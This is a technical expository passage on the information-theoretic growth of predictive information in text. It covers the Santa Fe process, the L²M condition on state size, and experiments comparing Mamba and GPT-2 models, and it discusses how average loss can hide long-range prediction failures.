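Dębowski discovered a simple source with power-law growth while visiting the Santa Fe Institute, and named it the Santa Fe process. The process starts with one fair coin flip for each whole number k, and Z_k is the result. These results never change, and they are the facts that the text will describe. Z₁ might record whether the key is in the piano, and Z₂ whether the woman has a brother.

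Then, for each position t in the text, draw a number K_t with probability p_k proportional to k^(−1/β), where β is between 0 and 1. This distribution makes a few facts come up constantly and most of them very rarely. For β = 0.5, fact 1 has a probability of 61%, fact 2 of 15% and fact 10 of 0.6%. The token at position t states the number of the fact and its value:

X_t = (K_t, Z_(K_t))

A text could begin (1, yes), (2, no), (1, yes), (7, yes), (1, yes). Which fact comes next is pure chance, and this contributes to the entropy rate. The answer "yes" or "no" carries one bit when a fact first appears and nothing afterwards, because the text never contradicts itself. Two neighbouring stretches therefore share one bit for each fact that appears in both. The chance that n tokens mention fact k is 1 − (1 − p_k)^n, which gives

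I(n) = Σ_k [1 − (1 − p_k)^n]²

A stretch of n tokens is likely to mention fact k if p_k is larger than about 1/n. This is true of roughly the first n^β facts, so I(n) grows as n^β. For β = 0.5, a stretch of 2,048 tokens mentions about 62 different facts, and the next stretch mentions about 36 of them again, so the two stretches share about 36 bits. Two stretches of a million tokens share about 810 bits.

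The facts could also be the binary digits of a single number between 0 and 1, so the source seems to have only one unknown parameter. The logarithmic formula fails here because it assumes that a small change in a parameter changes the text only slightly. If the number were the bias of a coin, a reader would need about a billion billion flips to learn its 30th digit, but in a Santa Fe text with β = 0.5, fact 30 comes up about once every 1,500 tokens.

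The shared information keeps growing only if the source has an unlimited number of facts. With only M facts, the shared information could never exceed M bits, and the source would be a hidden Markov model with 2^M states.

The facts may change, as long as they change slowly. In Dębowski's 2011 version, each fact flips now and then, and the power law still holds if flips are rare compared with mentions of the fact. *Multiperiodic Processes* (Dębowski, 2023) describes a simpler version in which a fact can flip only when the text mentions it. If it flips at 10% of mentions, each mention carries 0.53 bits about the next instead of one bit, so the shared information falls by almost half but grows with the same exponent. If facts change too quickly, the total shared information can be finite.

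The growth can also be uneven. *Hilberg Exponents* constructs a variant in which the reader knows long runs of the facts in advance. Shared information then barely grows over some ranges of length and catches up over others, so an exponent fitted to one range may not hold in the next.

### Infinitely many states

The proof for finite sources bounds the shared information by the entropy of the state, H(S), which is at most log₂ m. With infinitely many states, H(S) can be infinite, in which case the bound no longer limits the shared information. Travers and Crutchfield (2011), in *Infinite Excess Entropy Processes with Countable-State Generators*, built such a source from separate loops, one for each length i ≥ 2. Loop i repeatedly emits i − 1 ones followed by a zero. The source picks a loop at the start, with probability proportional to 1/(i log² i), and never leaves it. These probabilities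 fall so slowly that the choice of loop has infinite entropy. A reader who has seen two zeros knows the loop and the position in it, and can predict everything that follows.

The shared information grows without bound, but *On Hidden Markov Processes with Infinite Excess Entropy* (Dębowski, 2012) shows that in this example it grows only as log log n. The growth is slow because it takes many symbols to identify a loop. Loop 1,000, for example, needs a thousand symbols to complete one round. Dębowski changed the loops so that each one repeatedly emits its own number in binary, with the first digit replaced by the marker 2. Loop 13, which is 1101 in binary, now emits 2101 over and over, and loop 1,000 needs only ten symbols for a round.

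With this coding, the shared information can grow as a power law. Suppose the probability of a loop number with about d digits falls as d^(−α), where α is between 1 and 2. Such a number carries about d bits. The sum of d × d^(−α) over all lengths up to n grows as n^(2−α), so α = 1.5 gives β = 0.5.

A source can show a power law without staying in one loop forever. In Dębowski's last example, the source outputs a random number in binary, a row of separators, and the same number again, then starts a new block with a new number. The text before a cut shares information with the text after it only if the cut falls within a block. At any one cut, the shared information stops growing once the stretches on both sides extend beyond the block. The average over all cuts keeps growing, because longer stretches take in rarer and longer blocks. In a Santa Fe process, by contrast, *Hilberg Exponents* proves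 that practically every individual text shows the power law. Chen and colleagues report an average over many passages, which cannot distinguish these two cases, but the spread across passages could. Since such simple machines can produce a power law, Dębowski doubts that power-law growth alone is a sign of complexity, and regards it as only one of the necessary conditions.

### Four accounts of natural language

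Dębowski's explanation is that human texts resemble a Santa Fe process. This assumes that texts describe an endless collection of independent facts, that they do so repetitively and mostly consistently, and that a reader who starts anywhere can eventually infer each fact. The facts may be permanent, such as physical constants, or slowly changing, such as vocabulary, culture and the invented worlds of novels. Dębowski proved that, under certain technical conditions, a text of length n that describes n^β facts in this way must contain at least about n^β/log n different words, where a "word" is a repeated string that a compressor detects. This fits Heaps' law, also called Herdan's law, which is the observation that vocabulary grows as a power of text length.

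Nobody has identified such a list of independent facts in real texts, and Dębowski leaves that to future research. The facts may also run out. A single author actively uses between 1,000 and 10,000 different words. In collections by one author, the frequencies of rarer words fall off exponentially, while in collections by many authors they continue to follow a power law, though a steeper one. Dębowski doesn't know whether shared information changes in the same way.

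The hidden variable that Scheibner and colleagues suggest, such as a topic or style, would work like a bag from which the author draws words. If a finite number of parameters describes the bag, shared information grows logarithmically, and the code length levels off at the entropy of words from a single bag. Because web text shows no plateau, they conclude that this entropy must be below half a bit per character, or a few bits per word. That is very low for independently drawn words, since even a bag of 1,000 equally likely words takes about 10 bits per word. De Giuli's fits to the same web text have floors of up to 0.84 bits per character, or about 4 bits per token, which is still far below 10. A bag also has no word order, whereas Barenholtz found that earlier text helps more in its real order than when scrambled. Identifying the topic may explain some of the growth, but it can't explain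 all of it.

The reader may instead be uncertain about the grammar. The Random Language Model is a family of grammars with randomly drawn weights, in which each rule replaces an unseen symbol with two others or with a word. De Giuli supposes that each document has its own version of the grammar, with a switch for every rule, and that using a rule reveals the position of its switch. The text then gives one bit about its grammar for every different rule it uses. This is the Santa Fe calculation with rules in place of facts. If the weights vary enough, a few rules account for most uses, and the number of different rules grows as a power of the text's length. If the weights are nearly equal, almost every use involves a new rule, so what the reader has learned rarely helps later.

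The model also reproduces Heaps' law, including the slowing of vocabulary growth in very large collections. Its main weakness is that different data imply grammars of very different sizes. The code lengths imply about 50 to 140 unseen symbols, while word frequencies imply about 10,000. De Giuli can reconcile these estimates by assuming that each new rule reveals 0.05 bits instead of one, but then the code lengths no longer determine the size of the grammar.

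*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) models a text as a tree, splitting it at random into at most K chunks, then splitting each chunk in the same way down to single tokens. For K = 4, the tree has an entropy of about 3.6 bits per token, close to a language model's average code length of 3.7 bits on 925 stories from Reddit. When a language model divided real texts into meaningful chunks, the best-fitting K was 2 for children's stories written by AI, 3 for those written by people, 4 for fiction and 6 for poetry. The measured entropy rates rose in the same order.

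The close match in bits is hard to interpret. The language model derives each tree from the text, so the text must have at least as much entropy as the tree. If real trees carried 3.6 of the 3.7 bits, only 0.1 bits per token would be left for choosing every word once the chunk sizes were known. So real trees are probably much more predictable than random ones. Zhong and colleagues found that chunks in real trees match grammatical clauses far more often than random chunks do.

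The entropy rate cancels out of I(n), so a correct rate would not explain long memory. Random chunking alone creates little shared information between the two sides of a cut. Once the chunks that straddle the cut are known, the divisions on one side give no information about those on the other. At most one chunk per level straddles the cut, the number of levels grows as the logarithm of the length, and each chunk takes a logarithmic number of bits to describe. Shared information therefore grows no faster than about (log n)².

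The table compares the four accounts, using the exponents that Chen and colleagues fitted for the facts and De Giuli's for the grammar.

| Account | Growth of shared information | Increase from 2,048 to 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about a described world | a power, while new facts keep coming | 41- to 170-fold |
| Topic or style | a logarithm | about 2-fold |
| Effective grammar | a power that weakens with length | 2- to 9-fold, or less |
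| Hierarchical chunking | at most (log n)² | up to about 3-fold |

Measurements on book-length texts could therefore help tell whether the growth comes from a stock of facts or from a topic. They might not distinguish facts from grammar, because the exponents in both accounts are fitted to data. A better test would use texts that keep the sentence patterns of an earlier passage but change its people and events. If a reader has mainly been learning the grammar, the earlier passage should help almost as much as it did before those changes.

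The way uncertainty is spread across tokens is also evidence about the source. Learning a fact makes its later mentions nearly certain, while learning a topic makes many words slightly easier to predict. Web text shows the two patterns in roughly equal shares, which suggests a mixture of facts and topics. Some of the nearly certain tokens may come from phrases that web pages repeat word for word, so the test would be more informative on text without such repetition.

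Two-point mutual information is less useful for this purpose. In a Santa Fe text with β = 0.5 and unchanging facts, two tokens share 0.4 bits at every distance, and a topic that lasts for the whole text would also give constant mutual information. Either facts or topics could produce the slow decay in web text if they changed gradually over the text.

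## Does the growth of shared information rule out a fixed-size state?

In a Santa Fe text, the information that the past gives about the future grows without limit as the text gets longer. If the same is true of natural language, a long enough text must exceed the capacity of any fixed-size memory, which holds a limited number of bits. Chen and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem in March 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS later that year. The theorem holds for any model that runs on a real computer, but it doesn't give the text length at which the limit starts to matter. For one small published model, that length is hundreds of millions of tokens.

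### The theorem and its proof

Cut a passage of 2n tokens in half, and call the halves X and Y. Let Z be the history state that the model has built from all of X except its last token, x_n, which counts separately as the current token. If Z consists of d numbers and the vocabulary has M tokens, then

I(X;Y) ≤ C·d + log₂ M

where C is a constant, the number of bits that one stored number can hold. The probabilities behind I(X;Y) are the model's own, so the theorem limits how strongly the two halves can depend on each other in text that the model writes. The proof is a chain of four inequalities:

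I(X;Y) ≤ I(Z, x_n; Y) ≤ H(Z, x_n) ≤ H(Z) + H(x_n) ≤ C·d + log₂ M

The first is the data processing inequality, which applies because the model computes the probabilities for Y from Z and x_n alone.

The second inequality holds because mutual information is an entropy minus a conditional entropy, and the conditional entropy of a discrete variable is never negative. The third holds because the entropy of a pair is at most the sum of the two entropies, with equality when the two are independent.

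The last inequality comes from counting possible values. The current token is one of M, so it adds at most log₂ M bits, which is 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,280. If each of the d numbers in the state is stored in b bits, the state can take at most 2^(bd) values, so its entropy is at most bd bits. In this version of the proof, C = b.

The bound for hidden Markov models can be applied to the recurrent model as well as to the language. In *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that a recurrent model with B bits of state has at most 2^B configurations. When such a model generates text from a vocabulary of M tokens and reads its own output back, it is a hidden Markov model with at most 2^B × M states, one for each combination of configuration and current token. The past and future of its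 output therefore share at most B + log₂ M bits.

Physicists use the same kind of limit, as Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues point out in *Mutual Information Scaling Law for Long-Context Language Modeling*. A tensor network is a compact description of a quantum system with many particles. How entanglement grows with the system's size determines which tensor networks can describe it efficiently.

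### From the theorem to a growth condition

To connect the theorem's limit on models with the measurements on books and Wikipedia, Chen and colleagues consider a series of models of the same architecture, one for each text length, which may get larger as the texts get longer. Each model must capture all the predictive information in texts of its length. If this information, I(n), grows as n^β, as their fits suggest, but the number of stored values, d, grows more slowly, then C·d + log₂ M must fall below I(n) at some length, and the model for that length fails. So d must grow at least as fast as n^β, which they call the L²M (long-context language modeling) condition.

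A transformer with full attention passes without changing size, because its KV cache grows in proportion to the text. A fixed-state model can pass only if its designers give it a larger state for longer texts. Chen and colleagues conclude that this requirement offsets the efficiency of such models, which is their main attraction. "Offsets" is too strong if it means that the advantage disappears. Updating d numbers at every token takes at least about d operations, so reading n tokens with a state that grows as n^0.8 takes at least about n^1.8 operations, compared with n² for full attention. At a million tokens, the difference is still 16-fold if the constants are similar.

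The number of parameters a larger state requires also depends on how designers enlarge it. From 4,096 tokens to a million, n^0.8 grows 81-fold. If they widened every layer 81-fold, the number of parameters would grow about 6,600-fold, because most weights are in matrices that would grow in both dimensions. Storing more values per channel instead would add far fewer weights.

The institute where several of the researchers work describes the result by Chen and colleagues in stronger terms on its website, calling a fixed-size state "provably insufficient beyond a certain context length". That is a fair statement of the theorem if predictive information really keeps growing, but the proof holds whether that length is ten thousand tokens or ten trillion.

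### What one stored number can hold

The constant C is where the theorem depends on hardware. Without a limit on precision, a single number could hold an entire library. Take a vocabulary of ten tokens, numbered 0 to 9, and a state that consists of one number h, which starts at 0. For every token x, update it by

h_t = (h_(t−1) + x_t) / 10

After the tokens 3, 1 and 4, the state is 0.3, then 0.13, then 0.413. Its digits are the text in reverse, for a text of any length. A state space model performs this kind of update, keeping a fixed fraction of the old state at each step. The state stores the whole text with d = 1, so no finite C can satisfy the theorem.

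A computer stores numbers with limited precision. The common 16-bit format keeps 11 significant binary digits, or about three decimal digits. With this update, the newest tokens take the leading digits, and rounding already removes some of the information about the token from four steps ago.

In 1992, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a recurrent network with unlimited precision can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) explains that a handful of neurons can hold the machine's entire tape because each neuron has arbitrary precision. On real hardware, such a network would soon run out of digits. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) adds that the construction needs unlimited computing time after the network has read its input, whereas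 a language model has to produce a prediction after every token.

Under some assumptions between unlimited and fixed precision, C grows slowly with the text. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) allows any number of binary digits before the point but only a constant number, such as eight, after it. A layer of Mamba still can't store the text by adding each new token to the end of a growing whole number (3, then 31, then 314), because that would multiply the old state by ten at each step, and the layer multiplies it by at most 1. As long as the inputs stay within a fixed range, an entry of the state can grow no faster than the length of the text, so it needs about log₂ n digits before the point, which is 20 for a million tokens.

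That growth is enough for counting. According to the 2018 work on finite precision, the LSTM can in theory count without limit, while the simple recurrent network and a related gated design cannot. In practice, a 16-bit floating-point counter that goes up by one per token stops at 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049, and a 32-bit one stops at 16,777,216. Even without this ceiling, d·log₂ n bits would eventually fall behind a power of n, so the L²M condition still holds under the looser assumption, apart from a logarithmic factor.

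Chen and colleagues give two further proofs that don't treat the state as a list of bits. One assumes that a network stores different pieces of information along nearly perpendicular directions. The number of such directions grows at most exponentially with the dimension d, so its logarithm grows at most in proportion to d. The assumption is plausible for trained networks, but the proof relies on a generalised notion of entropy that they leave undefined.

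Their other proof assumes that all possible states lie within a bounded region and that a small change in the state causes only a small change in the entropy of the continuation. They cover the region with small balls, treat all states within a ball as the same, and count the balls. If the region is a thousand times as wide as a ball, this gives roughly ten bits for each number in the state.

The second assumption isn't strong enough, as the one-number memory shows. Its state always lies between 0 and 1, so the region is bounded. If the model uses it to reproduce the text backwards, each state leads to exactly one continuation, so the entropy is zero for every state. Both assumptions hold, yet a single number stores the entire text. The proof would work if it assumed that neighbouring states give similar probabilities to each continuation, not just that their continuations have similar entropy.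 This gap doesn't affect the version with discrete numbers, which is the one that applies to computers.

### What the condition asks for

A series of models passes the test of Chen and colleagues only if each model reproduces the predictive information exactly. For c = 4 and β = 0.8, two stretches of 2,048 tokens share 577 bits, and a model that captured 576 of them would fail, even though the missing bit might change the probability of one word in thousands. A practical criterion would allow a small error per token. With that allowance, Feng and Meng (2026) found in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* that for some simple sources the memory required doesn't depend on the length of the text.

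The test also compares only amounts of information. A model could fill the first half of every passage with random words and copy some of them into the second half. With the right number of copied words, it would match the predictive information of English to within a bit without capturing anything about English. Chen and colleagues state that their condition is necessary but not sufficient. A transformer with a single attention head that stored one number per token would satisfy the growth condition, since its cache grows in proportion to the text, but it would be nearly useless as a language model.

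Finally, the condition is asymptotic, so it describes growth and ignores constant factors. For any given length, some fixed size is large enough. Under this condition, a fixed state of 100 numbers could be too small for a short story, and one of 100 million numbers could be large enough for every book ever written.

The argument against a fixed state requires only that predictive information grow without limit. It doesn't depend on the power law, which the measurements support only up to a few thousand tokens. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that researchers have not systematically tested the main alternatives, in which information grows as a logarithm or a power of a logarithm. Logarithmic growth would also eventually exhaust any finite memory, though later than power-law growth would, so the institute's summary would still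 be true. A fixed state can be enough at every length only if predictive information has a ceiling.

### The room in a real model

Mamba-130M is a state space model with about 130 million parameters, the smallest of its family. A configuration file on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, gives it 24 layers with 1,536 channels each and 16 stored values per channel. The state therefore holds

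24 × 1,536 × 16 = 589,824 numbers

At 16 bits each, this comes to 9.4 million bits, a conservative figure for the model's nominal capacity. The file specifies 32-bit numbers, which would double it. Each layer also applies a short filter that combines each channel's current input with its previous three. By the strict definition of the history state, those previous inputs count as well, and they add 110,592 numbers.

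Storing a 4,096-token text verbatim takes 4,096 × 15.6 bits, or about 64,000 bits. Mamba-130M's state has room for 147 copies of it. Even without compression, a text would not fill the state until it reached 604,000 tokens.

*The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) gives the corresponding limit for models that make some errors. If a model recalls each of many independent symbols correctly with probability 1 − ε, its state needs at least (1 − ε) log₂ V − h(ε) bits per symbol, where V is the number of possible symbols and h(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. With an error rate of 10%, that is 13.6 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for perfect recall. Mamba-130M could then store at most 695,000 tokens, so allowing errors in verbatim recall raises the limit only slightly.

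To predict as well as possible, a model needs to keep only what bears on the rest of the text, which is far less than a verbatim record. With c = 4 and β = 0.8, the formula for predictive information is about 1.29 × n^0.8 bits. It reaches 9.4 million bits at

n = (9,437,184 / 1.29)^(1/0.8) ≈ 380 million tokens

That is as long as roughly 1,900 novels of 200,000 tokens each, which the model would have to read as one connected text. The table shows how the answer depends on the assumed growth.

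| What the state has to carry | Length at which it fills 9.4 million bits |
|---|---|
| every token verbatim | 604,000 tokens |
| predictive information, β = 0.95 | 82 million tokens |
| predictive information, β = 0.8 | 380 million tokens |
| predictive information, β = 0.5 | 4 trillion tokens |
| predictive information, logarithmic growth | about 2^3,400,000 tokens |

All the rows for predictive information use c = 4, which gives less information at a few thousand tokens than Chen and colleagues measured. Their direct fits, extended far beyond the data, would fill the state at a total length of between 90 million and 1.5 billion tokens. In the last row, each doubling of the text adds 2.8 bits, so the text would have to double 3.4 million times to fill the state, while 266 doublings of a single token would already produce about as many tokens as there are atoms in the observable universe.

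Trained models probably don't use all 16 bits of every number. But even with one usable bit per number, the state would hold 590,000 bits, and with β = 0.8 the bound would start to matter at about 12 million tokens. On a text of 4,096 tokens, where the direct fits give 1,800 to 2,400 bits, the bound could explain a failure only if the model used no more than about 0.004 bits per number.

A transformer of similar size uses far more memory. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers of width 768, and for each token it stores a key and a value of that width in every layer, 18,432 numbers in all. After 32 tokens, its cache is as large as the state of Mamba-130M. After 4,096 tokens, it holds 75 million numbers, 128 times as many as Mamba's state.

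### Experiments with artificial sequences

Chen and colleagues tested their prediction by training both kinds of model, with GPT-2 as one kind and Mamba and Mamba-2 as the other. The first data set was the artificial Gaussian sequences, whose block-to-block information grows as a power of length. They built these sequences in levels, starting with four independent random numbers, which they mixed so that each of the four results depended on all four draws. At each further level, they took three separate copies of the sequence from the level below, added an equally long row of fresh random numbers as the fourth, and mixed the four entries at each position. Each further level made the sequence four times as long, and they used lengths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096. They also made a small adjustment between neighbouring groups to give the sequence a linear order, because it would otherwise have a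 tree structure.

A single sequence of this kind has much less shared information than a real text of the same length, so the researchers ran 64 independent sequences side by side and treated the 64 numbers at each position as one token. Both the growth and the amount of shared information were then close to those of natural language.

The advantage of such data is that Chen and colleagues could calculate the true probability distribution of the next token at every position and compare it with the model's. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two is the excess loss. Nobody can calculate it directly on real text, because a high loss may mean either a poor model or an unpredictable passage. Chen and colleagues trained each model for 500,000 steps and generated new sequences at every step, so no model could memorize its data.

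At 256 tokens, Mamba did about as well as GPT-2, and models of different sizes performed similarly. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-2's excess loss was still about the same at every position, while the smaller Mamba and Mamba-2 models had got worse, and only much larger ones matched GPT-2. The L²M condition predicts this pattern, and Chen and colleagues regard the results as strong empirical support for it.

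The bit counts do not fit that explanation. At 4,096 tokens, the two halves of an artificial sequence share on the order of 2,000 bits, if the sequence resembles natural text as closely as intended. The researchers trained with 32-bit numbers, so a model configured like Mamba-130M has a nominal capacity of almost 19 million bits. Its state even has room for a complete copy of the sequence, which consists of 4,096 × 64 = 262,144 random numbers, less than half the number of entries in the state. The smaller Mamba models did fall behind as the sequences got longer, but the nominal capacity of their states was thousands of times what the task required.

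### Experiments with books

In the second test, Chen and colleagues cut the PG19 books into samples of about 5,000 tokens, each beginning at the start of a sentence. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and three sizes of Mamba from scratch on 4,096 tokens at a time. Each model read about 7.7 billion tokens in five passes through the data. The table gives each model's average loss on 10,000 held-out samples, converted to bits. It also gives the number of values each model stores by the end of a sample, calculated from the standard configurations.

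| Model | Parameters | Stored values at 4,096 tokens | Average loss, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 125 million | 75 million | 4.29 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 201 million | 4.00 |
| Mamba | 130 million | 0.6 million | 4.49 |
| Mamba | 370 million | 1.6 million | 4.15 |
| Mamba | 790 million | 2.4 million | 3.99 |

At similar parameter counts, GPT-2 outperformed Mamba by 0.19 bits per token in the small size and 0.15 in the medium size. Mamba needed more than twice the parameters to match GPT-2 Medium.

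The averages don't show where in the text the difference arises. The small GPT-2 and the small Mamba did about equally well on the early tokens of a sample, and GPT-2 pulled ahead later. The largest Mamba has twice as many parameters as GPT-2 Medium and, as expected, did better at the beginning, but GPT-2 Medium still caught up as the context grew. So the transformers gained more from additional context than Mamba did. Because the researchers scored every model on the same books, the comparison holds even though nobody knows the true entropy of the text.

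As a test of the theorem, this experiment has the same weakness as the first, because the smallest Mamba could have stored the entire sample verbatim many times over. The theorem requires a shortfall only beyond the length at which the state is full, but the gap in these tests opened within a few thousand tokens, where all of the models could still be perfect. Something other than nominal capacity, the number of bits in the state, must therefore be limiting the Mamba models. The limit is most likely their effective capacity, which depends on how they learn to write to the state and read from it.

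The comparison across sizes cannot isolate the effect of state size either, because the state grows fourfold from the smallest Mamba to the largest while the number of parameters grows sixfold. Larger models also store more vocabulary and more facts about the world, and any of these differences could reduce the loss. Chen and colleagues caution against concluding that Mamba is the inferior architecture, since a large Mamba can still be more efficient to run than a smaller transformer.

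Other comparisons at equal size have favoured models with a fixed-size state. *M²RNN* (2026), which proposes a recurrent network whose state is a matrix, reports results for models of 410 million parameters on LongBench, a set of tasks on long documents such as summarising reports and completing code. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, which both have a fixed-size state, averaged 14.3 and 17.3, while a transformer averaged 8.1. The transformer beat Mamba-2 on only one of the eight tasks, completing code that spans several files. It had the lowest average of the three even though its growing cache satisfied the L²M condition throughout.

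These scores are poor evidence that a fixed-size state is enough, because all three models score low and a benchmark of this kind tests the ability to follow a task as much as memory. They do show that at this scale, and at lengths far below the point where the bound starts to matter, the size of the history state does not determine which model does better.

A direct test of the theorem's mechanism would change only the size of the state, which is easy in Mamba. Raising the number of stored values per channel from 16 to 64 would quadruple the state of the 130-million-parameter model and add only about 4% to its parameters. If storage limits the model, the version with the larger state should fall behind the transformer later in the text. This holds even if the effective capacity is much lower than the state's size suggests, as long as it grows with the number of stored values. With β = 0.8,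 the larger state should let the model keep up for about 5.7 times as much text. If the model falls behind at the same place, the limit comes from how it has learned to use its state, and more storage will not help.

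## How much does a bounded state cost in prediction?

A model fails the growth condition of Chen and colleagues if it misses a single bit of the predictive information, so the condition doesn't measure how much worse the predictions get when the state is too small. A natural measure is the extra loss per token, in bits. The average over a text is usually small, but it can be small even if the model completely fails to predict the word "piano" twelve pages after the text says the key was put in the piano.

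### The loss from an incomplete state

Let X be the text so far, Z the state that a model has built from it, and Y the text to come. The model's loss on Y is −log₂ of the probability it gives to Y, which is the sum of its losses on the individual tokens. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are the true ones given Z, and it is then H(Y|Z). For a predictor that sees the whole past, the lowest average loss is H(Y|X). The difference is the excess loss:

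H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y)

The first equality holds because X determines Z, so a predictor that has X gains nothing from Z. The second is the chain rule. A state of B bits cannot carry more than B bits about anything, so

excess loss ≥ I(X;Y) − B

In the story about the key, page two gives 2 bits of information about the last word, and the name of the room gives 1, so a model that keeps only the name loses at least 1 bit. A model loses more than this bound if it predicts the wrong probabilities from its state, or if it drops parts of Y while reading Y.

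With c = 4 and β = 0.8, two stretches of 2,048 tokens share 577 bits. A model that kept nothing from the first stretch would have a loss at least 577 bits higher on the second, or 0.28 bits per token. A 300-bit state would lower this minimum to 0.14 bits per token. For stretches of a million tokens, the shared information is 82,000 bits, or 0.08 bits per token, and for a billion tokens it is 0.02 bits per token. In general, the total extra loss grows as n^β, while the extra loss per token shrinks as n^(β−1) and tends to zero for any β below 1. The total matters for text that the model writes itself, but training and most evaluations use the average per token. The direct fits of Chen and colleagues give 1,800 to 2,400 shared bits for stretches of 2,048 tokens, so a model with no memory of the first stretch would have an extra loss of 0.9 to 1.2 bits per token. The example with c = 4 may therefore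 underestimate the loss for books.

Y here is the entire continuation, whereas a language model trains only on the next token. *Generative Sequence Modeling for Infinite Memory Processes via Predictive States* (Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi, 2026) shows that a model whose next-token predictions are always exact cannot lack information it needs later. If a state is updated only from its old value and the new token, and at every step it contains all the information the past provides about the next token, then it also contains all the information the past provides about the whole future. A state without the hiding place would fail when the sentence about the piano arrived, because no update could have put the fact back. But the theorem requires exact prediction at every step, which is a much stronger condition than a low average loss.

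### What an average conceals

Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a fact from many pages back, and a model without that fact gives the right token 1/32 of the probability it should have. The model's loss is 5 bits higher on each such token, which adds 0.005 bits per token on average. In the experiment with books, the small GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium differed by 0.29 bits per token, almost sixty times as much. A model could therefore get every one of these tokens wrong with little effect on its average loss.

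Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, used LongEval, a test in which a model must return a number stored in a given line of a long prompt. Most of the expected answer is fixed wording that can be predicted from the question, and only the digits require memory. They tested two models on prompts of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens. Perplexity on the digits followed the models' accuracy closely, while perplexity on the other tokens had almost no relation to it.

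Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues compared each token's probability given the full context with its probability given only a short stretch, such as the last 64 tokens. In a collection of government reports, the full context raised the probability more than sevenfold for fewer than 10% of tokens. They then computed perplexity only on tokens that gained this much and that a strong transformer could predict. Across a range of models, this measure correlated at −0.96 with scores on LongBench, the set of long-document tasks, whereas ordinary perplexity had no correlation with them. The measure misses any tokens that the strong transformer fails to predict from distant text.

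The same contrast appears between architectures. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares a full-attention transformer with six hybrids that alternate full attention with sliding windows or with fixed-state layers such as Mamba-2. All seven models had nearly identical loss on held-out web text throughout training. They differed widely early in training on tokens that need distant context, but these gaps shrank with more training.

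A model's average loss can approach zero even when it gives the wrong answer. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved this for the task of copying a string of bits. If a transformer of a common type copies ever longer pieces of one endless string with complete certainty, then at every sufficient length there is another string that it copies wrongly, and its average loss on these other strings tends to zero. They also tested Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, on strings of zeros and on strings of zeros that end in a one. As the strings got longer, the probability the model gave to the final one collapsed, while its average losses on the two kinds of string converged. Each wrong bit adds a limited amount to the total loss, which is averaged over the whole string. Transformers keep every token in their cache, so this failure is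 not due to the size of the state.

Average loss still measures part of what distant text contributes, namely the slow fall in uncertainty about ordinary tokens, which made up about half of the gain that Scheibner and colleagues found. But a model can fail badly on a few of the tokens that become almost certain and still have a good average loss.

### Recent text as a substitute for memory

Sharan and colleagues proved that a predictor with a short memory can do nearly as well, on average, as one that sees the whole past. If the past and future of a source share I bits of information, the best predictor that sees only the last I/ε tokens has an average excess loss of at most ε bits per token.

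To prove it, cut the text at any point and call everything before the cut X. Compare two readers over the next ℓ tokens, y₁ to y_ℓ. The window reader always sees the last ℓ tokens, and the cold reader sees only what comes after the cut. At token y_j, the cold reader has seen j − 1 tokens. The window reader has seen the same tokens and ℓ − j + 1 earlier ones, so its average loss cannot be higher. The cold reader's excess loss on this token is

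I(X; y_j | y₁ … y_(j−1))

By the chain rule, these terms add up to I(X; y₁ … y_ℓ), which is at most I. The window reader therefore loses at most I bits over ℓ tokens, or an average of at most I/ℓ bits per token. This bound equals ε when ℓ = I/ε.

Each time a reader without the past predicts badly, it learns something about the past from the next token. It can learn only I bits this way, so the bad predictions must eventually stop, however old the relevant events are. The source that repeats a string of 1,024 binary symbols has I = 10 bits, so a window of 100 symbols is enough for an average excess loss of 0.1 bits, even though the source's past determines its future a million symbols ahead.

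For text generated by a hidden Markov model with m states, a predictor that sees only the last (log₂ m)/ε tokens can come within an average of ε bits per token of one that sees the entire past. For some such models, the window cannot be shorter than a fixed fraction of this length. The theorem covers how much information recent text contains, but not how hard it is to learn to use it. A predictor that counts what followed each window in its training data would need far too much data, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different windows of ten tokens. Under a standard assumption about computational hardness, Sharan and colleagues show that for some hidden Markov models no efficient algorithm can learn from much less data.

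"Prediction with a Short Memory" interprets its theorem as a negative result for language, since a predictor that ignores the distant past can have nearly the best possible average loss. Its example is *Sunspring*, a short science fiction film whose script was written by an LSTM. Most of the script's sentences make sense, but it has no plot. The paper suggests scoring models only at chosen points in a text, or giving more weight to rarer words.

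In this form, the theorem gives no useful bound if shared information grows without limit, because I is then infinite. But the proof only needs the information that the past shares with the next ℓ tokens. If uncertainty falls as h + c k^(β−1), an unlimited past shares about (c/β)ℓ^β bits with the next ℓ tokens, so the average excess loss is at most (c/β)ℓ^(β−1). Calculating the average excess loss directly from the uncertainty curve gives about cℓ^(β−1), so the bound is too high by a factor of 1/β, or 1.25 for β = 0.8.

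*How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data* (Morawski, Després and Rehm, 2025) states the link more generally. The minimum excess loss of a predictor limited to k tokens equals the amount by which one more token of past would raise the predictive information about an unlimited future. Any growth law for predictive information therefore determines the excess loss from a short window. For a source with p unknown parameters, this loss is about p/(2k) nats, so with 400 parameters a window of about 2,900 tokens reduces it to 0.1 bits. The table gives the windows for the growth laws used earlier.

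| Uncertainty above the entropy rate at token k, in bits | Window for an excess loss of 0.3 bits | Window for an excess loss of 0.1 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4/k | 13 tokens | 40 tokens |
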